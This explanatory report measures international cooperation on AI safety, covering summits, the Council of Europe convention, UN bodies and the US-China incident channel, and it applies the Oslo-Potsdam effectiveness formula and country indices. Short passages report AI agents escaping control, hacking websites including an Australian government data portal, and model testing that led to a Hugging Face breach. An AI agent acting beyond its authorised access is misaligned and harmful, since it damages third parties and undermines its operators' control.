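# Measuring the extent and effectiveness of international cooperation on AI safety

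## What is international cooperation on AI safety, and what parts of it can be measured?

International cooperation on AI safety is the joint work of governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence to keep the technology from causing serious harm. Most of it dates from 2023, when the British government invited ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first summit on the subject. Since then governments have issued declarations, opened a treaty for signature, linked their testing institutes in a network and founded a scientific panel at the United Nations. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for telling each other about AI incidents. Measuring this cooperation means finding out how much of it there is and, with much more difficulty, whether it has made anyone safer.

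### The risks, and why they cross borders

AI safety concerns are mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. People can misuse such a model to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. A system can also cause damage by accident. Another concern is loss of control, especially over "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. An agent may act in ways its operators never authorised and cannot easily stop. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, lists hacking, bioweapons and out-of-control agents among the dangers that the United States and China share. Agents have already escaped control on a modest scale. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

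Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on the stalled AI treaty, describes a dispute over how much harm AI could cause. Some researchers warn of global catastrophe, while others think the alarm is overdone and distracts from discriminatory algorithms and faked videos.

The risks cross borders most plainly when the developer is in one country and the victim in another, as in the Australian case. Developers offer their models over the internet, and one that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. Very few countries can build frontier systems, so most governments face risks from systems developed under another country's laws. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly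 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026).

Competition also gives each country a reason to let others act first on AI safety. A country that makes its developers test their models bears the whole delay, while other countries share the benefit. Camelli and de Mooij therefore treat AI safety as a collective action problem. However good its domestic rules, no government could by itself remove the danger that an intrusion by AI agents is mistaken for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has argued that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

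### Cooperation is more than agreement

Political scientists usually define cooperation as Robert Keohane does in *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about how states work together when no dominant power keeps order. In his account, governments cooperate when they change their policies to suit what others want or are likely to want, through a process of coordination such as bargaining. He distinguishes this from harmony, in which each government follows its own interest without regard for the others and its policy happens to help them anyway, so nobody needs to adjust. In discord, governments' policies get in each other's way, and the governments fail to adjust them or do not try.

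Under Keohane's definition, cooperation presupposes actual or possible conflict, so rivals can cooperate, and close friends may have nothing to cooperate about. A government can therefore restrict a rival's access to technology and promise to cooperate with it without contradiction. In November 2026, Washington stepped up its efforts to keep advanced AI technology from China. Within days, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, promised to work together more on AI.

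Applied to AI safety, cooperation means governments or companies adjusting what they do to take account of each other, *beyond what each would have done alone*. That last condition makes cooperation hard to measure. For example, the European Union ratified the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU). The EU attached a declaration, reproduced in the Treaty Database under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, undertaking to apply the convention's obligations to private companies through its own AI Act. But EU legislators had passed that Act in June 2024, twelve weeks before the convention opened for signature. As far as companies are concerned, this looks closer to harmony than to cooperation. The dates alone can't settle the question, though, because the EU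 took part in drafting the convention while its legislators were working on the Act, and either text could have shaped the other.

### From output to impact

Researchers who study environmental treaties, including Arild Underdal, divide the effects of an agreement into three steps. The *output* is what the agreement produces on paper, such as declarations, rules, memberships and reports. The *outcome* is a change in what governments or companies do. The *impact* is a change in the problem itself, which for AI safety is the risk or the harm.

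To illustrate the differences, suppose twenty governments promise that no developer will release a frontier model in their territory until testers independent of that developer have examined it for dangerous capabilities.

The output can be measured in an afternoon by reading the text, listing the signatories and checking whether it defines "independent", "frontier" and "release". Some outputs are less clearly documented. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Anyone counting outputs has to decide whether to include remarks made on television.

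Measuring the outcome requires looking at the models. Suppose that developers released ten frontier models in the year before the pledge and independent testers examined six of them. In the year after, developers again release ten, and testers examine nine. Compliance, the match between what a party promised and what it did, is then 90%, but testers examined only three more models than the year before, and even that increase may have happened without the pledge. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and announced further ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Those agreements cover evaluations before release, and the United States made them without any such pledge. If it signed one, it would appear to comply well from the first day. The right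 comparison is with the counterfactual, what would have happened without the pledge, and the year before is only a rough substitute for it.

The number of tests counted depends on what qualifies as a test. A US presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but the order does not directly mention testing. Counting every such period of access as an independent test would overstate the outcome. A better measure would record how much access the testers had and whether a bad result ever delayed a release. National laws are a borderline case. Passing a law is a government action, so it counts as an outcome, but a weak one until developers change their behavior.

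Impact depends on more than whether the signatories comply. If testers find that one of the nine models can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer removes that ability before release, the risk falls, provided that no comparable model is available elsewhere. If a developer outside the twenty countries publishes one a month later, the signatories may have barely reduced the risk despite complying fully.

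A pledge can also cover the wrong stage of a model's development. In July 2026 OpenAI's testing of unreleased models led to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A promise to test before release would not have prevented the breach, because the harm came during testing. At a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants pointed out how little outsiders can see of the safety measures inside AI companies, and one argued that the breach made the risks more alarming.

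Progress on one step can coincide with delay on another. The EU ratified the Council of Europe convention in May 2026. That summer it finalised an amending law that delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although it had undertaken to apply the convention to companies through that Act. A count of ratifications would not show this delay. Signing, complying, changing behaviour and reducing risk therefore need separate measures. Adding those measures up is not enough to judge effectiveness, which is how much an arrangement improves on what would have happened without it.

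### The main arrangements in late 2026

| Arrangement | Began | Members | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Bletchley, November 2023; then Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Varies by summit; companies also attend | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Ten founders: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | No |
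| Council of Europe convention on AI | Opened for signature September 2024 | 21 signatories; only the EU has ratified | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force; not in force by October 2026 |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | May 2023 | The G7 countries and the EU; companies report voluntarily | No |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created August 2025 | 40 experts, with a three-year remit | No |
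| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025; first session July 2026 | All 193 UN member states | No |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Announced September 2026 | The two governments | No treaty; details of the channel still open in mid-November |

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Several have changed their names, including the British one, which is now the AI Security Institute. The institutes' international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

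The convention is the only entry with a claim to be legally binding, but it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification would not count toward those three. Until then, as Portfolio explains, signatories have only the duty under general treaty law not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. The convention is also about human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than AI safety specifically. According to the Council of Europe's summary, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence or most research and development. Much of the danger from frontier models arises in these areas.

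The other arrangements are looser. The UN's Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion where nobody negotiates a text, and the panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The Hiroshima process rests on a reporting framework for AI companies, updated in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues found that the G7 leaders' texts from their Évian meeting a month later did not mention the process. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the US and Chinese announcements together. They match closely, except that the White House wrote of "SI" where the Chinese government wrote of "AI".

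The table leaves out much international activity on AI because safety is not its main purpose. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal centred on shared innovation and development. The American-led Pax Silica initiative, with 24 signatories, deals with supply chains for chips and minerals. Even within the UN, safety is hard to separate from other aims. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Counting everything with "AI governance" in its title would give a very large number (Camelli and de Mooij cite 2,220 initiatives worldwide as of November 2025), but it would be a poor measure of cooperation on safety.

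### Who would use the measurements

Negotiators have the nearest deadline. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, and negotiators will have to decide whether to renew the Dialogue, change it or let it lapse. The UN panel plans a brief on how effective different governance instruments are. Negotiators would benefit most from evidence on outcomes, meaning whether any government acted differently because of an earlier promise, and which kinds of promise had that effect.

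The UN gave the Global Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. A foreign ministry or foundation with a fixed sum to spend could fund the Dialogue, a testing institute or another summit, and would want to compare what the money spent on each had achieved.

Ratifying the convention may change very little in a country whose law already meets the requirements. But it would still count as one of the five ratifications needed to start the Conference of the Parties, where officials from member governments are to judge how far parties carry out the convention. A legislature that considered only the change at home when deciding whether to ratify would miss this effect.

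Critics also want these measurements, for different purposes. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If measurements convincingly showed that three years of summits had changed nothing, Trump could cite them as a reason to withdraw from such meetings, and Ansari as a reason to replace the meetings with law.

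## When would cooperation on AI risk count as effective?

Measuring effectiveness requires first choosing a standard. Researchers who study international agreements have used several, and the choice can lead to opposite conclusions about the same arrangement. Trump and Ansari, for example, could agree on every fact about the AI summits and still disagree about whether the summits worked. Ansari wants a pause, so she would consider a summit a failure if developers carried on as before. Trump might consider the same summit a success because it imposed no regulations.

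### One forum, judged four ways

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance does well by some standards and poorly by others. The easiest standard to apply is whether an arrangement did what its founders set out to do. The General Assembly created the Dialogue as an informal forum where governments, companies and scientists would compare practices and discuss the reports of the UN's scientific panel. Delegates met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), a report from a think tank at Fudan University in Shanghai. The Dialogue has therefore met its modest stated goal. Camelli and de Mooij had a more ambitious goal for it, a roadmap with six annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They spread that work over two sessions, so by their standard the Dialogue can't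 succeed before May 2027.

A stricter standard is whether governments or companies act differently afterwards. A government could take a full part in the Dialogue by sending a delegate to Geneva to read out a prepared statement, and still change nothing. To credit the Dialogue by this standard, one would need evidence that some ministry used an idea from it.

An even stricter test is whether the arrangement solves the problems that led governments to create it, which is how Oran Young defines effectiveness in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (2011). Two days of discussion can make AI less dangerous only through what people do later, so the Dialogue could meet its stated goal every year without reducing the risk.

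The Dialogue does best on fairness. All 193 UN members may attend, whereas Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that have no part in the other international initiatives on AI governance. They concede that the G7 or the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring together the governments, companies and communities that AI affects. A small deal could still reduce risk without being fair. If the US and China privately agreed to keep their AI agents out of each other's power grids, and kept to it, they might lower the danger for everybody, though 191 other governments would have had no say. Wide participation doesn't guarantee a fair result either, because every country could join the discussion while the computing power stayed in the same few places.

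### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

The most explicit attempt to measure problem-solving on a numerical scale comes from researchers in Oslo and Potsdam who studied environmental treaties. In 1992 Underdal asked separately whether a regime, meaning a set of international rules and the institutions around it, made a difference and whether it solved the problem. An agreement can make a large difference to a problem that remains mostly unsolved, or no difference to one that was going away by itself. Helm and Sprinz combined the two questions in a single score in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000).

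The analyst first chooses what to measure. Helm and Sprinz recommended a measure between output (the rules) and impact (the change in environmental damage), because governments may ignore rules, while damage responds slowly and data on it are often poor. For air pollution, they chose the percentage cut in emissions. A rough equivalent for AI is the share of frontier models that independent testers examine before release. This share is more closely tied to the risk than the number of signatures on an agreement, and much easier to observe than the risk itself.

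The analyst then needs three values of that indicator: the actual result, the result there would have been without the arrangement (the baseline), and the collective optimum, which Helm and Sprinz define as what a perfect regime would have achieved. The score is

effectiveness = (actual result − result without the arrangement) ÷ (collective optimum − result without the arrangement)

The denominator is the room for improvement, and the numerator is the part of it that the arrangement achieved. A score of 0 means the arrangement changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved everything possible.

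In a hypothetical case, independent testers examine 50% of frontier models before release under an international agreement. Without the agreement, they would have examined 30%. Under the best agreement open to the parties, they would examine 90%, because testing the rest would not be worthwhile. The agreement has therefore added 20 of a possible 60 percentage points, for a score of 0.33. An official could establish the 50% by counting, but the other two figures are estimates, and the score depends heavily on them.

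| Actual share tested | Share without the agreement | Collective optimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 45% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 45% | 60% | 0.33 |

The last row has the same score as the first, although its agreement added only five points of testing rather than twenty. Anyone who publishes such a score should therefore publish its three inputs too.

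An error in the baseline distorts the score more than an equal error in the optimum when the score is below 0.5, and less when it is above 0.5. In the first row, a one-point error in the baseline moves the score by about 0.011, and a one-point error in the optimum moves it by half as much. Voluntary arrangements only a few years old probably score near the bottom of the scale, so estimating their baseline deserves most of the effort.

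The score can also go below zero. If a weak international pledge had replaced a stricter national law under which testers would have examined 55% of models, the agreement would score −0.14. Helm and Sprinz expected actual results usually to fall between the baseline and the optimum, which is a reasonable assumption for pollution treaties. It is less reliable for AI because governments sometimes cite an international pledge as a reason not to legislate.

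### What happened with acid rain

Helm and Sprinz tried the method on the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, whose parties promised to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. They scored 25 European countries, including some that had not signed, because sulphur from a non-signatory does as much harm. For AI, this would mean counting frontier models from every country that builds them. Emissions across the 25 countries fell by 49%. Experts estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without the protocol, and Helm and Sprinz put the optimal reduction at 62%, which gave a score of 0.39.

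If the experts were right, Europe as a whole would have made a cut of more than 30% without the protocol, so judging the 49% cut by the stated goal overstates the protocol's success. The collapse of Eastern European economies might explain nearly all of the fall in that region, according to an earlier version of the paper (Helm and Sprinz, 1999). The example also shows why a treaty's own target makes a poor optimum. The target here was a smaller cut than the no-protocol baseline, so the formula would have produced a meaningless result. Governments also seldom accept obligations that they are unwilling to meet, so a target tends to reflect what they found easy to accept.

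The 41% came from interviews with officials, environmental campaigners and academics in ten countries, averaged with the estimates of one long-standing expert who covered the whole region. The 62% took more work to derive. In the baseline, country *i* acts alone and cuts its emissions until the cost of removing one more tonne (*c*) equals the damage that tonne would do at home (*d<sub>ii</sub>*), ignoring the damage from emissions that the wind carries abroad. In the collective optimum, it keeps cutting until *c* equals the damage the tonne would do in all countries together (the sum of *d<sub>ij</sub>*, the damage in country *j*, over every *j*).

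Helm and Sprinz had data on the costs and on how sulphur travels, but no reliable figures for the damage, so they inferred it from the baseline. If governments would have stopped cutting there, the cost of cutting another tonne at that point shows how much harm they believed a tonne did to their own country. Helm and Sprinz also had to assume how fast damage grows as pollution rises. They got the optimum of 62% by assuming that damage grows with the square of the excess pollution. When they assumed that it grows in a straight line, the optimum rose to 76% and the score fell from 0.39 to 0.24. For nitrogen oxides, the subject of a second protocol, the same change lowered the score from 0.31 to 0.11. They preferred the squared version because a straight line ignores how the benefit of a further cut shrinks as the air gets cleaner. That is a sensible reason, but the choice matters, since switching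 to a straight line lowered both scores by more than a third.

Scores for single countries could be even more fragile. Helm and Sprinz put Switzerland's baseline at 55% and its optimum at 56%, which left the protocol almost no room to improve on the baseline. One extra percentage point of emission cuts therefore raises the country's score by 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same problem would arise for a country whose developers already submitted nearly all their models for testing.

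*The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes* (Sprinz and Helm, 1999) also proposes the method for global problems such as climate change, so AI's worldwide reach does not rule it out. The lack of data is a bigger obstacle. Scientists could estimate what share of Poland's sulphur came down in Sweden, but there is no accepted way to estimate how the danger from an untested model is divided between the developer's own country and everyone else.

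### Young's objections and the reply

Young criticized the method in 2001, and *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) sets out his objections and answers them. Several concern the baseline, which Helm and Sprinz had described in theory as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which each government does the best it can for itself given what the others are doing. Young replied that some situations have more than one such equilibrium, so the theory may not yield a single baseline. He also thought the equilibrium left no room for coordination. If so, it describes a worst case, and using it as the baseline overstates the regime's effectiveness. He further objected that a model of governments bargaining leaves out population, economic growth and technology, which can change a problem whatever governments decide.

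Hovi and his co-authors accepted the point about multiple equilibria but thought the worst-case objection went too far, partly because governments may care about more than material self-interest. If they do, an equilibrium can already include a good deal of cooperation. They also replied that the sulphur baseline came from interviews with experts who knew how much countries were cooperating before the regime began. They agreed that some forces were missing, but said that every theory in political science leaves something out and that Young had offered nothing demonstrably better.

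They also argued that an analyst with a wrong baseline can still tell whether the regime is improving, as long as the estimates for two successive years are wrong by about the same amount. That condition may well not hold for AI. Suppose testers examine 50% of frontier models one year and 60% the next, and the optimum is 90%. An analyst who keeps the baseline at 30% sees the score rise from 0.33 to 0.50. But if by the second year developers would have submitted half their models for testing even without the regime, the true score has dropped to 0.25. The baseline could plausibly move that fast, given how quickly the US government's testing agreements multiplied without any international pledge.

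Young's other main criticism was of the collective optimum, which he called "an essentially contested concept". An economist would stop cutting pollution when the next cut costs more than it is worth, while an ecologist might insist on staying below the level at which forests begin to die. He also complained that the score ignores side effects and who gains and loses, so a regime could score highly while doing more harm than good overall, a prospect he found "disturbing". For example, if an AI testing rule were so expensive that only the three largest companies could afford to comply, the share of models tested might reach the optimum simply because everyone else had stopped building them.

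Hovi and colleagues accepted that people disagree about the optimum. They had used one dimension for simplicity, and said the same formula would work with other standards, such as equity. They also agreed that researchers should seriously consider adding further effects later. One effect Young had in mind was learning, which a score based on visible behaviour misses. This omission probably matters more for AI than for sulphur, because governments are still working out how to test frontier models, and cooperation might help them for years before any indicator changes.

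In *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, Young (2003) found the reply unsatisfactory. He liked the idea of a scale from 0 to 1 that allows comparisons, but held that the problems with the baseline and the optimum remained unsolved, and he rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. In *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) answered that their method was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They pointed out that most of the alternatives establish only whether a regime made a difference. Without an optimum, an evaluator can report that testing rose by 20 points, but not whether that is nearly enough or far too little.

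For AI, Young's argument against single scores is more convincing, because the inputs to such a score are much weaker than they were for sulphur. Hovi et al. still have a point about the optimum, because a government deciding whether to press for a stronger agreement needs some idea of what a good one would achieve.

The exchange mostly left aside the problem of time, which Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argued the method doesn't handle adequately. An optimum for AI may not stay valid for long. A target of testing 90% of models before release would have seemed ambitious in June 2026 but incomplete a month later, after the Hugging Face breach.

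### Why the optimum is disputed for AI

Acid rain was an easy case in one respect, because the parties could argue about how far to cut sulphur but nobody wanted more of it. With AI, governments and their critics disagree about which direction of change is better.

People who want frontier AI development to slow down would reject the share of frontier models tested as an indicator. If developers released no frontier models for a year, which is the outcome a pause is meant to achieve, the share would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Supporters of a pause would need another measure, such as how much computing power developers use to train their largest models.

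The US government regards slowing down as a loss. After the September summit in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead over China of at least a year and said he did not want to open it up. Yet the two governments had just agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, so he evidently saw some use in cooperating. A government with these priorities might accept testing as long as it delayed nothing, and might put the best achievable share at 60% where a more cautious one would say 90%. In the invented case, that choice doubles the score to 0.67, so a party that asks less of an agreement will tend to rate it more highly.

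In China and much of the developing world, the emphasis is on access to AI. Yao, who heads the project team at Fudan and does not speak for the Chinese government, describes security as a minimum requirement for everyone, but also wants governance to make AI accessible and affordable to more countries. Yao fears that developing countries will remain suppliers of data, consumers of foreign products and followers of other people's rules. To prevent this, Yao proposes building up local computing power, skills, models for neglected languages and tools for safety evaluation.

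Several governments are already spending money to this end. Brazil has planned about $4 billion of AI investment over four years, and in Malaysia a local company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and the open models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and others, makes a similar argument. It has one chapter on AI's risks, including major global ones, and another on equal access. It also criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. The US government considers keeping its lead part of a good outcome, whereas these writers see the concentration of AI in a few countries as part of the problem.

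Some people put present harms, such as discriminatory algorithms, ahead of any future catastrophe. They could cite the World Internet Conference team's figures from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, and over 60% involved matters such as digital security, privacy, human rights and transparency. Part of that rise may reflect better recording. Still, an agreement to test whether frontier models can help with pathogens would do little to reduce the number of incidents. The declaration on information integrity that Camelli and de Mooij propose, which covers faked content and elections, would do more.

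These differences can reverse the sign of a score, even when governments agree on what happened and what caused it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agreement raises the number of countries whose researchers can run a frontier model on their own machines from 20 to 30. A government that wants wide access and puts the optimum at 120 countries scores this at 0.10, a small step forward. A government that fears the spread of dangerous models and puts the optimum at 10 countries scores it at −1.

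Perfect safety can't serve as a neutral optimum. Helm and Sprinz gave the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which would be good in principle but seems prohibitively expensive. Every party to the AI dispute has to decide how much benefit to give up for safety, and each would decide differently.

### Scoring only the aims that parties share

Evaluators can avoid the dispute by scoring narrow aims that the parties share rather than the overall goal. Yao recommends something like this for negotiations, with clear red lines on security and room for differences on development. Olav Schram Stokke proposed a similar approach to measurement in a 2012 book on splitting regimes into parts for evaluation. Spilker's review of the book, *Does Disaggregation Facilitate Our Understanding of International Regimes?*, presented it as a new approach to studying effectiveness.

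Prompt warning of dangerous incidents is the obvious candidate. Both Trump, who doesn't want to slow anybody down, and Ansari, who is campaigning for a pause, could support it. The indicator might be the share of serious incidents affecting another country that its government hears about within a day. Everyone would place the optimum near 100%, so there would be little dispute over what is usually the most contested number in the formula. The baseline would still be hard to find, because governments also learn of incidents from the press and the companies.

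When parties agree on the direction of change but not on how far it should go, an analyst can report the improvement in percentage points. If one government considers 60% the optimal level of testing and another considers it 90%, both can accept that an agreement raised testing by 20 points. They can then argue separately about how much remains to be done, a distinction similar to the one between Underdal's two questions.

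Hovi and colleagues suggest bringing opposing interest groups together to agree on an upper benchmark, without asking them to support any policy for reaching it. In their example, industry representatives might agree that avoiding dangerous climate change requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 50–70%, but still think the cuts aren't worth the expense. Similarly, an AI company could accept that testers would examine 90% of models in a well-run world, but lobby against a law that would achieve this.

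The drawback of narrow scores is that the aims rivals share are likely to be the easy ones. An incident channel between two countries could score close to 1 while competition between them made serious incidents more frequent, and a minister who quoted only the score would mislead people. The choice of aims is also political. If American and Chinese officials picked the aims they agree on, access for poorer countries would probably not be among them, however high other governments rank it.

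Adding more aims to the list helps, provided that nobody averages the results. If cooperation scores 0.9 on incident warnings and 0.1 on access, an average of 0.5 gives the two aims equal weight, but the parties disagree about their relative importance.

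## How is the extent of cooperation counted?

Most published figures on AI cooperation measure its extent rather than its achievements. The simplest are counts of the governments that have signed a text. Others combine dozens of indicators into a score or grade for each country. Either kind could serve as the "actual result" in a formula like the Oslo-Potsdam one, but only if what it measures is related to the risk, and often the connection is weak.

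### Counting signatures

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration at Bletchley in November 2023. In Seoul six months later, only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and China did not. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, signed in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. In New Delhi a year later, about 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and Britain.

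The number of signatories dipped and then grew rapidly, roughly tripling overall, while the share of the text devoted to safety shrank. The Bletchley declaration was mainly about the risks of frontier AI, including catastrophic ones. The Paris text was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the New Delhi one about spreading access and benefits. This shift away from safety may help explain the growth in signatories. A better measure of cooperation on safety alone would be a list of what each declaration commits its signatories to do, and by when. All four lists would be very short, and none of the commitments would be legally binding.

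The Council of Europe convention currently has 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council's own list from June 2026 has 20 names, and the Dutch government's online record of signatures, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, adds Albania, which signed on 15 June. Fifteen of the signatories are among the Council's 46 member states, five are other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the last is the EU, which ratified on 15 May.

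Even this count depends on how the EU is counted. France, Germany and the other EU countries are not on the list because the EU signed instead of its members. Counting the EU once gives 21 signatories, while counting its 27 members gives 47 countries and allows the single ratification to be described as covering 27. Neither count is wrong, but a government that wants the convention to look popular will prefer the larger one.

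Signing a summit declaration creates no legal duty, and signing the convention creates only a duty not to defeat its object and purpose. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but until its institutions start work it mostly serves as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting human rights as soon as they sign, while the burdens come with ratification, which can require a parliamentary vote, agreement between ministries, a legal review or new domestic laws. Ratification is therefore better evidence that a government intends to act.

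Signatures also stay on the list when a signatory's policy changes. The United States was among the first to sign, in September 2024, under President Biden. It still counts as one of the 21, although President Trump opposes international regulation of AI.

Ratification counts have their own weakness, because every ratification has equal weight. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed the convention. If those four ratified, the EU's ratification would make five, enough for the convention to enter into force. The four countries have well under a million inhabitants between them, and none has a frontier developer. Entry into force would matter legally, but it would do little at first to reduce the danger from frontier models.

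### A score for each country

Composite indices are meant to measure more than signatures. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 countries on 39 indicators, grouped into four pillars: how developed a country's AI industry is, how difficult its circumstances are, what governance tools it has, and how well governance works in practice. The United States came first with 72.3, followed by China with 68.5, and South Africa came last with 34.4.

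Only two of the 39 indicators measure international engagement. One covers participation in international governance mechanisms, and the other covers participation in writing technical standards for AI. Together they form one of the seven dimensions in the pillar on governance tools. The averages Zeng and colleagues publish for richer and poorer countries are consistent with weighting the four pillars equally in the total score. If the seven dimensions are also weighted equally within their pillar, engagement makes up 1/28 of the total, or about 3.6%. Going from no engagement to the maximum would then raise a country's score by about 3.6 points, slightly less than the gap between the United States and China.

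Cooperation makes up only about 4% of the overall score, so the total is a poor measure of it. Britain, France and Japan stood out for their involvement in international governance, but finished sixth, eighth and seventh respectively. A country could climb the ranking faster by building data centres or supercomputers, which count towards the development pillar, than by cooperating more. That weighting is reasonable in an index designed to check whether a country's governance keeps pace with its industry.

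China (82) and India (66) score highest on the index's "governance effectiveness" pillar, which includes public attitudes to AI, the share of women among AI researchers, open models and the number of papers on AI governance. None of these shows what governance changed. High public trust in AI could even come from people not hearing about its failures. Another pillar, which covers a country's circumstances, gives lower scores to countries with more documented AI incidents, so a government could lose points for setting up a good public register of incidents.

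The 2025 edition expanded to 40 countries and 43 indicators, so a country's position is not directly comparable between the two editions. A rise or fall may reflect the new set of countries or indicators.

### A tier for each indicator

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It divides 22 indicators into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a legal duty to report AI incidents. A written rule for each indicator converts the answers into a tier, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D. The report does not weight the indicators or publish overall scores or rankings.

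This avoids the biggest problem with the AGILE Index, because a country's data centres cannot make up for its lack of a warning system. The reader can also look at the cooperation indicators separately. For taking part in international mechanisms (indicator 6.1), 14 of the 24 countries reached tier S or A, which the World Internet Conference team describes as "relatively stable arrangements". Only 7 did so for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises (6.2). The team concluded that countries mostly take part in dialogue, while routine information sharing and joint exercises are still at an early stage.

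That may well be true, but the rules exaggerate the contrast or could do so. The table applies rule 6.1 to two invented countries.

| Fact recorded under 6.1 | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a specialist body on AI safety or governance | No | Yes |
| Has taken part in AI talks at the UN, OECD or similar since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Is a participating member of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Yes | No |
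| Has signed a joint international statement on AI | No | Yes |
| Takes part in joint evaluations or shares evaluation methods | No | Yes |
| Has hosted an international AI governance conference since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| **Tier** | **A** | **B** |

ISO and IEC, the two organisations that publish most international technical standards, have a joint committee that writes standards for AI. Tier A requires a country to belong to that committee, take part in multilateral talks, and do at least one of the following: join a specialist body, take part in joint evaluations, or host a conference. A country that sits on the committee, has sent delegates to UN talks and once hosted a conference therefore gets an A, even if it has never tested a model with anyone else. A country that does everything on the list except sit on the committee gets a B.

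Attending UN talks barely distinguishes countries, since all 193 members can join the Global Dialogue. A seat on the standards committee probably distinguishes them more. Standards are useful, and writing them together is cooperation, but it is hard to see why a committee seat should be required when a joint evaluation is optional.

The rule for 6.2 is stricter. To reach tier A, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. It must also have either signed an information-sharing arrangement that covers AI or issued a joint warning or guidance with a foreign institution. Tier A therefore requires a country to have practised something under 6.2 but not under 6.1. If the team had made joint evaluations compulsory for tier A under 6.1, the count of 14 could only have stayed the same or fallen, and the gap between it and the 7 under 6.2 might have been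 much smaller.

An A under 6.2 also doesn't show that a warning would arrive. A country can earn an A with a signed arrangement and one exercise, even if it has never warned anyone. It may know of few incidents to warn others about, since only 6 of the 24 countries reached tier S or A for incident reporting at home.

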